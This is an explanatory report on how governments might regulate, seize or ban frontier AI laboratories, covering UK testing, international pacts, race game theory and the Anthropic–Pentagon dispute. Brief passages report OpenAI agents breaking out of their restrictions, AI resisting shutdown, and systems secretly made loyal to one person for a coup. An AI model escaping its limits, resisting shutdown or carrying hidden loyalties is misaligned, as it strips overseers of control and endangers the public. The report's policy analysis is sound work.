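The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models before and after release. Like the US Commerce Department's much smaller testing centre, it has no power to block a release. Developers decide how much access to give it, and some give extensive access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and versions of its models that do not refuse dangerous requests. Testers need these models to learn what someone could do with a model after getting past its safeguards. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of an attack found by British and American government testers.

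The institute cannot demand a model, insist on more time or punish a developer that ignores its findings. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that British officials have told AI companies they expect full visibility of new models and have threatened legislation to secure it. Such a law could most easily be applied to Google DeepMind, because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. But Google, which has owned the company since 2014, might respond to a strict law by moving work out of Britain.

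Reliance on American companies may also affect British diplomacy. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not join them. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought Burnham should have, and told LBC that the UK stayed close to Washington partly because of its special access to American models. Despite that access, the UK reportedly had to lobby for the return of Anthropic's models in June and, according to Hospodářské noviny, was refused.

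### Burnham's global pact

On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants to agree during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
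3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could fairly easily turn the aims on reporting and outside checks into rules. No government can guarantee that AI will do what people want, because researchers do not yet know how to make it do so. The institute was due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

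The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could block the compact. Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Burnham might still win American support for a narrow agreement on reporting incidents, since the six companies in Trump's accord have already promised outside audits.

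At home, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but announced no requirement that they accept it. The government has budgeted another £500 million to test advanced AI and defend public services against cyberattacks. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services, which are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not regulate the laboratories whose models hackers might use.

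### The Paris Call

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit independent testers and build ways to shut their models down, while governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The British prime minister and the American Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither country signed. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration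 on AI safety and security*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The Call shows that states and companies can agree on a text, but not yet that they can bind each other. A better test of that will be whether the signatories publish their test results, especially those that embarrass a company, in the shared public database they promised.

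### Comparing the three approaches

| | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Written filing rules, but officials also act informally and can undo finished deals | Published duties and penalties, with a changing timetable for some of them | Voluntary testing, with a threat of legislation |
| Power to stop a model | Officials can keep a service from the Chinese public | The Commission can order a model off the EU market | The institute has none |
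| Dependence on foreign laboratories | Low, though China needs foreign chips | High | High, though Google DeepMind is based in London |

The EU's approach is the most predictable for developers, because a company can read its duties and the maximum fine before it launches a model. On paper, the EU also has broader power to stop a model than China has under its filing system, since the Commission can act over hacking or loss of control as well as forbidden content. But the Commission may be reluctant to order a leading American model off the market, because European hospitals and businesses would lose a tool that their competitors abroad kept, while the laboratory could go on training its successor. Beijing can block a service with less disruption, because Chinese users can switch to another domestic model. Neither Beijing nor the Commission can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

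Neither the EU nor the UK has had to control a leading laboratory at home, so the comparison cannot show whether their methods would work on one. OpenAI and Anthropic also answer to Washington and to their own investors, so their cooperation with Brussels and London may owe little to European law or British diplomacy. If Chinese laboratories trail American ones, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the Chinese state's interference and how much from American export controls, which limit the chips those laboratories can buy.

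## What is the case for drastic state action?

No government has yet seized a leading AI laboratory or outlawed a whole class of advanced AI. The main arguments for doing so concern military force, competition between firms, theft of models, democratic legitimacy, and AI that nobody can control. They support different measures, from having the state hold the most powerful models to banning anyone from building them. Several are better arguments for strict rules on private laboratories than for a takeover.

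### Force

The argument from force runs as follows:

1. A state can make and enforce laws only while no private group can defeat it by force.
2. Advanced AI may soon be as powerful as the strongest weapons.
3. A company with the final say over such AI would hold power that the state could not overrule.
4. Therefore the state must take the final say itself, by coercion if necessary.

The economics writer Noah Smith defends this view in the Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, written about a week after the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic. He notes that an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. The bomb's owner could destroy a city before anyone could stop them, even though one bomb would not defeat the US military. Smith thinks that a company in sole control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable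 than any person, would in effect rule the world. He is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's style, but he concludes that laboratories must submit to the state.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, bases his version of the case on how powerful states behave. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, he takes up Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and argues that if AI really is that important, the United States will not tolerate a company that builds it and then sets conditions on its use. In his view, either the company accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes its chief executive. Thompson accepts that current models do not rival the US military. His argument is mostly a forecast that states will use coercion, which does not show that coercion is justified.

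A state that dislikes a supplier's conditions can usually buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, agreed that private firms should probably not set policy for the military, but thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and publicly explained why. Thompson himself wrote that one could see replacing Anthropic as the proper end to the dispute, and he favoured new laws and stronger oversight for AI surveillance. Sometimes there may be no good substitute, as the National Security Agency's reported use of Claude Mythos suggests. Congress could then pass a law setting out when a laboratory must supply the state and on what terms.

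Smith's deeper worry is about who possesses the AI, which buying elsewhere does not address. Forcing Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions would not have addressed it either, because the company would still have held the weights. Governments usually regulate dangerous private possessions. Private companies build tanks and fighter jets, for example, but the state decides who may buy them. Smith wants governments to consider treating AI agents as weapons too, though he sees the downside. Governments let the public drive cars, which can also kill crowds of people, because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy.

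### Competition between firms

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI laboratories, calls for the state to help slow every laboratory at once, because any laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind. Axios reported that one signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

People often call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks that may make it sound harder than it is. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other slows down. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, and his illustrative risks work equally well for two firms, A and B:

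- If both firms slow down, the risk of catastrophe is 10%.
- If a firm wins a race, it expects a 50% risk. If its rival wins, it expects a 60% risk, because it trusts its own safety work more.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

Suppose also that a firm values winning at 100 points, sharing the market at 80, losing the race at 40 and catastrophe at 0. Each cell below gives A's expected points, then B's.

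| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 72, 72 | 16, 50 |
| A races | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If both firms slow down, each has a 90% chance of 80 points, an expected 72. If only one races, it has a 50% chance of 100 points, an expected 50, and the other has a 40% chance of 40 points, an expected 16. If both race, each can expect 33 points, the average of 50 and 16.

A does better by matching what B does. It scores 72 points instead of 50 by slowing down when B slows down, and 33 instead of 16 by racing when B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each firm mainly needs confidence that the other will slow down, and regular inspections might be enough to provide it.

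The result changes if the firms think racing is safer. Suppose they expect a 20% risk of catastrophe whoever wins. Slowing down together is still worth 72 points to each, but a firm that races alone now expects 80. If its rival races, it expects 56 by racing too and 32 by slowing down. Each firm therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 56 instead of 72. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so confidence that the other firm will slow down no longer solves it, but a penalty of more than 24 points for racing would.

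In both versions the state can change the firms' behaviour without owning them. Seizing every laboratory would end the race at home, but so would a large enough penalty, and seizing only one would leave the others racing. A takeover has a clear advantage only if inspectors cannot tell whether a firm is racing. This is hard to tell because laboratories do much of the relevant work in private, which is a good reason to place evaluators inside them, as Amodei proposes. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic rules and worries more that attempts to restrain AI across many countries would concentrate power.

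It is less certain that every laboratory would slow down if the others did. Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, so a firm will sometimes stop briefly on its own. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic wants strict limits. He noted that the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft in October. Common Dreams says that draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. If Bullock is right, Congress should not let the laboratories write the common rules. His evidence is also a reason to include penalties, since a firm that prefers racing will not stop just because its rivals have.

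### Theft of models

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project. One of his main reasons was that private firms could not protect the most advanced models from hostile states by themselves. That year the research organisation RAND described five levels of security for model weights. Only the highest would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and RAND thought that laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

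An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives this argument some support. The company took nearly two weeks to discover that its own agents had broken out of their restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. This is only indirect evidence about theft, since the agents were not foreign spies, but a company that fails to notice its own software escaping might also miss a skilled intruder.

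The state can impose strict security without buying the laboratories. Private companies build America's stealth aircraft and nuclear submarines, and the government vets their staff, inspects their sites and can withdraw their clearances. Anthropic has already passed such vetting. Congress could require similar protection for every model above some level of ability, have intelligence agencies help, and fine laboratories that did not comply.

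State ownership does not guarantee security either. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, and the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England, used one of them. A single government site would be easier to guard than six companies' data centres, but a thief who got in would find everything there. The state could make guarding somewhat easier without ownership by requiring each laboratory to keep its best weights in a few approved locations.

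### Legitimacy and profits

Another argument is about democracy and fairness:

1. People should be able to remove those who make decisions that affect everyone.
2. The heads of a few laboratories make such decisions, and the public cannot remove them.
3. The public bears the risks of AI, so it should share the profits.
4. Therefore the public should own the laboratories or control them.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, goes further and would seize the companies without paying for them. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting, under which regulators would block a model only if the harm exceeded 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Whatever the right threshold is, he has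 a good point that a company should not choose how much danger everyone else must accept. But the Defense Production Act, which he wants to use, no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution would require compensation.

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a more limited case, for nationalising parts of the industry, according to Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*. Khanna answers that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. The two roles conflict because a government that owns a laboratory loses money when its own regulators delay a model.

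Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that David Sacks warned nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and might leave the United States with a system of social control like China's. The risk depends on what limits the officials in charge. If a president could secretly order a state laboratory to monitor critics, voters might never learn of it, and the president would control the strongest AI as well as the army. A private laboratory that faces competitors, courts and a regulator could be more accountable than such a state laboratory. Schneier and Sanders therefore rely on oversight by Congress in their plan for public laboratories. Their plan is democratic only to the extent that this oversight works, and the argument for public control is much stronger if an independent board and the courts can also stop an abuse.

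Altman accepts that elected governments should outrank private companies, but he does not endorse public ownership. In March 2026 he wrote that he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He also promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thought it would violate the Constitution. Courts normally decide what the Constitution allows, so under this promise OpenAI keeps some of the discretion he says belongs to public institutions.

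The public can share the profits without controlling the laboratories. A profits tax would do this, though perhaps not soon, as Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected $44 billion in losses from 2023 to 2029. Non-voting shares would let taxpayers gain earlier if the company's value rose, but taxpayers would lose if it fell. A government that mainly wants AI to serve the public can also build its own models. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

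### Prohibition

Advocates of a ban think it would be a mistake for the state to take over the race:

1. An AI that people could not control might kill or disempower humanity.
2. Nobody knows how to reliably control an AI more capable than people.
3. A change of owner would not solve this problem.
4. Therefore the law should forbid anyone to build such an AI.

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September.

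The sponsors narrowed their public description of what they would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, they described AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Current models already match people at a wide range of tasks, so the first wording might have outlawed products on sale.

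The bill would work in several steps:

1. All development of advanced AI pauses while the government sets up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and writes safety rules.
2. After the pause, developers need federal approval before they deploy an advanced system, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) explains.
3. The department monitors models throughout their lives. It supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.
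4. People who break the rules face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as dissolving the firm and permanently ending its business.
5. The United States seeks agreements with other countries and uses tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

Some laboratory employees support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told its sponsors that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

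Superintelligence is hard to define in law. A law would have to say which people a model must outperform and on which tests. A developer might discover only after training that a model met the definition, which would make a 20-year sentence hard to justify. It would be even harder to show that a model could overthrow a government, because nobody can test this safely. Officials would probably have to use a substitute, such as the amount of computing power used in training, which would ban some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

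Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that testing models one at a time will fail because scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, Common Dreams reported. That is a reason to stop well before the danger point. But it also means the new department could not be sure which models the ban covered, so it would need a wide safety margin and would have to forbid many useful systems.

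Carlsmith points out that governments could enforce part of the ban by controlling the supply of chips. They would find it harder to detect a company that made an existing model more capable through better training methods, particularly if it never released the result.

A ban would also sacrifice benefits. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of what AI could do for people, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unless Congress repealed it, a permanent ban would still apply even if researchers later learned how to control AI. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have supported a conditional ban, which would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for building it. Sanders's staff quoted their statement in a March draft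 of a bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). These conditions address much of the objection about lost benefits, and developers would still have to prove that superintelligence is safe.

Critics of a ban also need a plan for the case in which only restraint would prevent a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks governments should at least build the means to slow or stop AI development, and use them if the evidence becomes strong enough. He would still allow safety research, since a delay is meant to give that research time. This proposal is easier to defend than an immediate permanent ban, because governments can prepare inspections and chip controls before anyone agrees on a definition of superintelligence.

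The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes a vote on the Sanders–Casar bill more likely, but President Trump could veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### Forecasts and endorsements

Altman and Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data software company Palantir, have both discussed nationalisation, and Altman came closer to endorsing a form of it. He wrote in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted by Futurism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman was tentatively judging what would be best, not asking the state to take over OpenAI, and he also said such a project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton thought Altman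 did not want a government takeover, at least for the time being.

Karp has mostly issued predictions and warnings. In March he said that if AI companies took white-collar jobs and refused to serve the military, the public would turn against them and the state would nationalise their technology. Gioino (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that he called this a "danger for our industry". He had a direct interest in the dispute, because Palantir used Claude in its products for the military.

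The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026) said in its headline that full nationalisation was coming, but in the quoted remarks Karp predicted only that within two years people would think Sanders had asked for too little. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that Karp calls for a partnership between the state and the software industry in his book *The Technological Republic*.

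In September Karp gave a different reason to expect nationalisation. He argued that laboratories facing unlimited liability might ask the government to take them over, and he doubted that they could sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* reports that he told CNBC he was unsure whether the government should do it. But Anthropic listed its shares two months later. Investors may be underestimating future lawsuits, but fear of them has not yet forced Anthropic to ask the state for a rescue.

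## What is the case against drastic state action?

Most arguments against drastic state action are about takeovers. Critics say that a takeover would give too much power to whoever runs the government, that officials could not run a laboratory well, and that rival states would feel threatened. These worries apply less to a ban or a blacklisting, but arguments about property rights and the value of waiting apply to almost any coercive step that is hard to reverse.

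### Concentrated power

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, gives two examples from the Cold War. In 1989, East German border guards did not shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm, and broke protocol by not reporting an attack. Patel expects AI systems to do most military and government work within 20 years. If those systems always obeyed, nobody would be able to refuse.

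Surveillance has also needed a lot of labour. In East Germany about 1% of the population worked as informants, on top of the secret police's full-time staff, according to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). The same share of Americans would be about 3.4 million people. Patel estimates that an AI model could instead check one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year, to $300 million after two years. His figure covers only the computing, and the government would still have to obtain the footage.

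Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power:

1. Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
2. Someone secretly makes AI systems loyal to one person, and those systems build the same loyalty into the models they help to develop.
3. A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack military equipment or plan a coup.

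A state monopoly would make all three easier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rival laboratories have the expertise to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best models, which gives the public and other institutions abilities closer to the government's. A single project would have less reason to share its best models. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any one of several laboratories could.

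Courts would lose influence too, because they can act only when somebody sues. Anthropic had the money and the motive to challenge its exclusion in 2026, and won one of its two cases. A state laboratory could hardly sue the president, and its employees might face prosecution if they revealed a secret programme.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the greatest danger is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He wrote this in a column, which he quotes in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), and gave the Vietnam War as an example of the United States misusing its power.

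The best reply is that the head of a company could seize power too. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to plant secret loyalties, because they control the staff and systems that build each new model. Competition protects the public from them only while several laboratories are roughly level. Patel accepts this, and says that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he would not want it to be a private company. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the front, so a government takeover would have removed a real check. A takeover would remove much less of a check if one company had used automated research to pull far ahead of the others.

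A government could also design its project to spread power, by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models and forbidding the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a government can repeal them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Its researchers think centralising development would probably do more harm than good, but they call the overall effect very unclear. They say they might be wrong if separate laboratories could not be made secure or if regulation could not stop the laboratories from racing.

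Independent laboratories are also a weaker check on government surveillance than they appear. Patel expects that even if every leading laboratory refused to help, the government could use freely available models for the same surveillance about a year later. Laws that limit what officials may do with AI would therefore protect people for longer than a company's refusal would.

Patel also worries that regulators could use a vague term such as "autonomy risk" to ban a model because it refuses unconstitutional orders. The same objection applies to a ban on superintelligence if the law lets regulators define the term.

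### Capacity

Cowen also doubts that the state could keep up with private laboratories. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state has far more control over the economy. Top researchers can earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. For example, only six people managed to enrol through HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, on its first day in October 2013, though a team that included engineers from private technology firms had it working for most users about two months later.

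NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, likewise compares Washington's pace to that of "an entrenched committee". Its members have an interest in keeping the state out, but some supporters of regulation also think governments would struggle. David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants governments to regulate AI companies more seriously, told Canadian legislators in testimony published on openparliament.ca that it would be very difficult for governments to match the companies' expertise, partly because the companies pay so much more.

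A former engineer at a leading laboratory, jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that much of what makes a laboratory successful is impossible to seize. Nobody has a fixed recipe for a leading model. Researchers rely on judgement and luck as well as on written methods, and much depends on how particular people work together. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars to leave its rivals, and in early 2026 it still had not caught up. The essay imagines how government pressure could ruin a laboratory:

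1. The government forces the laboratory to remove some of a model's refusals.
2. The staff comply slowly, and a few senior researchers resign. Many of them are already rich enough not to need the job.
3. Investors begin to fear a seizure, and the laboratory struggles to raise the money it has promised to pay for computing power.
4. The government guarantees those payments in return for board seats, and adds reporting rules and security clearances that slow the work further.
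5. Customers leave for competitors, and the state ends up controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind.

This is a thought experiment, and events in 2026 give it only limited support. Anthropic improved its models faster than before in a year when the government blacklisted it and briefly shut off two of its products. But nobody forced the company to retrain Claude, the step that starts the decline in the essay.

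Supporters of a government project can reply that the state does not have to run a laboratory itself. DuPont ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission kept such arrangements after the war, and contractors still operate 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The contractors' employees are not civil servants, so they can earn more than government salary scales allow. One of these laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, began operating the world's fastest supercomputer in 2024. The state could own an AI laboratory in the same way and leave its managers in place.

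This answers the objection that officials are bad at running technical organisations, but researchers may still leave for a competitor unless the state takes over every laboratory at once.

A milder alternative would copy Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the US government paid several companies to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* bases this proposal on a forecasting exercise. Participants doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the necessary talent is specialised and scattered. They also found that private laboratories were poorly protected against foreign spies, which they thought the government could help fix. The vaccine model works when companies and officials want the same thing, so it would not help a government that wanted a laboratory to stop its work or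 do something the laboratory had refused to do.

The capacity objection may weaken as AI does more of the research. jhallard notes that a laboratory with 200 irreplaceable researchers may break under government pressure, whereas one with 15 executives and largely automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. On this view, a takeover would be easier if the government waited. The delay would also make it more dangerous, because some of the researchers who could ruin a takeover by resigning could also refuse to help an abusive government.

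### Rival states

Some advocates of a government project want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this aim is self-defeating. They accept two of the usual assumptions behind it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

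If Chinese leaders believed this too, they would see an American project as a threat to China's survival. They could try to steal its work or attack its data centres and chip plants before it finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. The United States could tighten security to keep China from copying its progress, but that would give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to escape the danger and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but other countries could detect its use of chips and electricity. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would mean a close race with little time for safety. They also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly started a military conflict. This is weak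 evidence about how real governments would act, because players in a game do not risk their own cities.

A takeover could provoke China more than private competition does. Forethought suggests that China might respond by merging its own AI projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. But American laboratories already race one another and Washington already restricts China's access to chips, so Chinese leaders may see a national effort whether or not the state owns the companies.

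It is also uncertain how much faster a single project would go. It could pool the country's computing power, but Forethought thinks bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might cancel out some or all of the gain.

Katzke and Futerman think that the United States and China could both choose restraint out of self-interest. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. Leaders who thought a Chinese superintelligence was as bad as an uncontrolled one would build their own. But if inspections could reduce the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%, the same leaders would do better to hold back.

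They treat this situation as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt between firms. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will. The threshold is this low because a lone racer gains so little. If a lone racer scored 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. A government that trusted its own safety methods, or badly wanted military dominance, might well think 9 was the right score.

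The main reply to the argument about rival states is that a single project could more easily bargain and slow down, because it would face no American competitor and might have a longer lead. A country 12 months ahead could pause for six and still be in front. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that only a government could gather a coalition of democracies and enforce limits on the spread of superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Forethought has published a researcher's tentative case for developing advanced AI through an international project, which might look less like one country's bid for dominance.

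The bargaining reply has two weaknesses. Forethought points out that leaders who justified a takeover by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down afterwards. There may also be no willing partner to bargain with. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI.

A government also doesn't need to own laboratories to make such an agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. Congress could require AI companies to accept similar visits, though these would be harder to carry out because data centres also do ordinary work. Laboratories develop their strongest models from commercial ones, so a superintelligence project seems unlikely to be as easy to tell apart from civilian AI as Katzke and Futerman expect.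 If inspectors could solve this problem, Katzke and Futerman's argument against a national takeover would support a ban on superintelligence that both countries accepted.

### Property and trust

A state can discourage investment and cooperation without taking over anything. Dean Ball made this argument in *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, a few days after Defence Secretary Hegseth announced his boycott of Anthropic. Ball thought the Pentagon should simply have cancelled Anthropic's contract instead. He had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, so he was not an automatic critic of the administration.

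Ball noted that defence contracts often restrict how the military uses a product. For example, a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions, and a telecommunications company may exclude some countries from its service. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's limits, it could have written a purchasing rule against such limits in classified work, including work by subcontractors. Hegseth instead threatened what Ball called "corporate murder".

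To show why this matters beyond Anthropic, Ball imagined the military asking Google to sell it everyone's search records and threatening to blacklist the company if it refused. Google would be paid, but it could not set the terms or freely decline the sale. Ball thinks private property means little if the state can do this whenever it cites national security.

He also expected practical harm. Investors who feared that the government might destroy an AI company would demand higher returns, so the industry would build fewer data centres and power plants. Foreign customers would also lose confidence. Ball said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that when foreign governments worried about changes of power in Washington, he used to tell them to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, not the US government. That reassurance fails if officials can make a company's products unusable. President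 Macron responded to the June export controls by promising more money for French AI companies, which supports Ball's prediction to some extent.

Coercion might even drive suppliers away from the military. Patel points out that defence work is a tiny part of many technology companies' revenue. If such a company came to depend on Claude for most of its work and had to choose between Claude and the Pentagon, it might keep Claude.

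Anthropic's later success seems to contradict Ball's prediction about investment. In October, the company filed for what PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) said could be the largest share sale in history. It sold shares at $83, and they closed 17% higher on their first day, at $97.17, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They traded at around $88 the next morning, when the Pentagon's Emil Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply-chain risk. Shares often move this much after a listing, so it is hard to say whether his remarks had any effect.

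The valuation shows that an excluded company can still raise huge sums, even though the exclusion may have harmed it. Suppose investors expect a stake in a laboratory to be worth $100 million in ten years, then begin to see a 3% chance each year that the state will destroy the company. The stake's expected value falls to about $74 million. If better products then double the company's prospects, the expected value rises to about $147 million. The price goes up, but the stake is still worth over a quarter less than the $200 million investors would expect without the threat.

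Investors also had reasons to think the threat had shrunk. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly opposed the formal designation but wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that it would not be too disruptive. Judge Lin's injunction then held back the broader measures. *AI新創Anthropic IPO前關係回暖 曾遭美國國防部列供應鏈風險* (方, 2026) reported that relations with the White House had improved by June, which was likely to reassure investors before the listing. But the same Taiwanese report quoted a PitchBook analyst who thought the wider damage to Anthropic's business would probably continue until the company settled its dispute with the Pentagon.

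According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic told investors that the government's actions could cause material losses of revenue and that officials might impose similar measures again. Companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how large the losses would be.

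In *Clawed*, Ball wrote that if AI improved very quickly, customers and governments might accept the political risk because they could not do without American models. That is roughly what happened in 2026. But he expected them to treat their dependence as a weakness and switch once they had a good alternative. Smaller companies may also suffer more than Anthropic did, because few could survive a boycott for the months it takes to get a court ruling.

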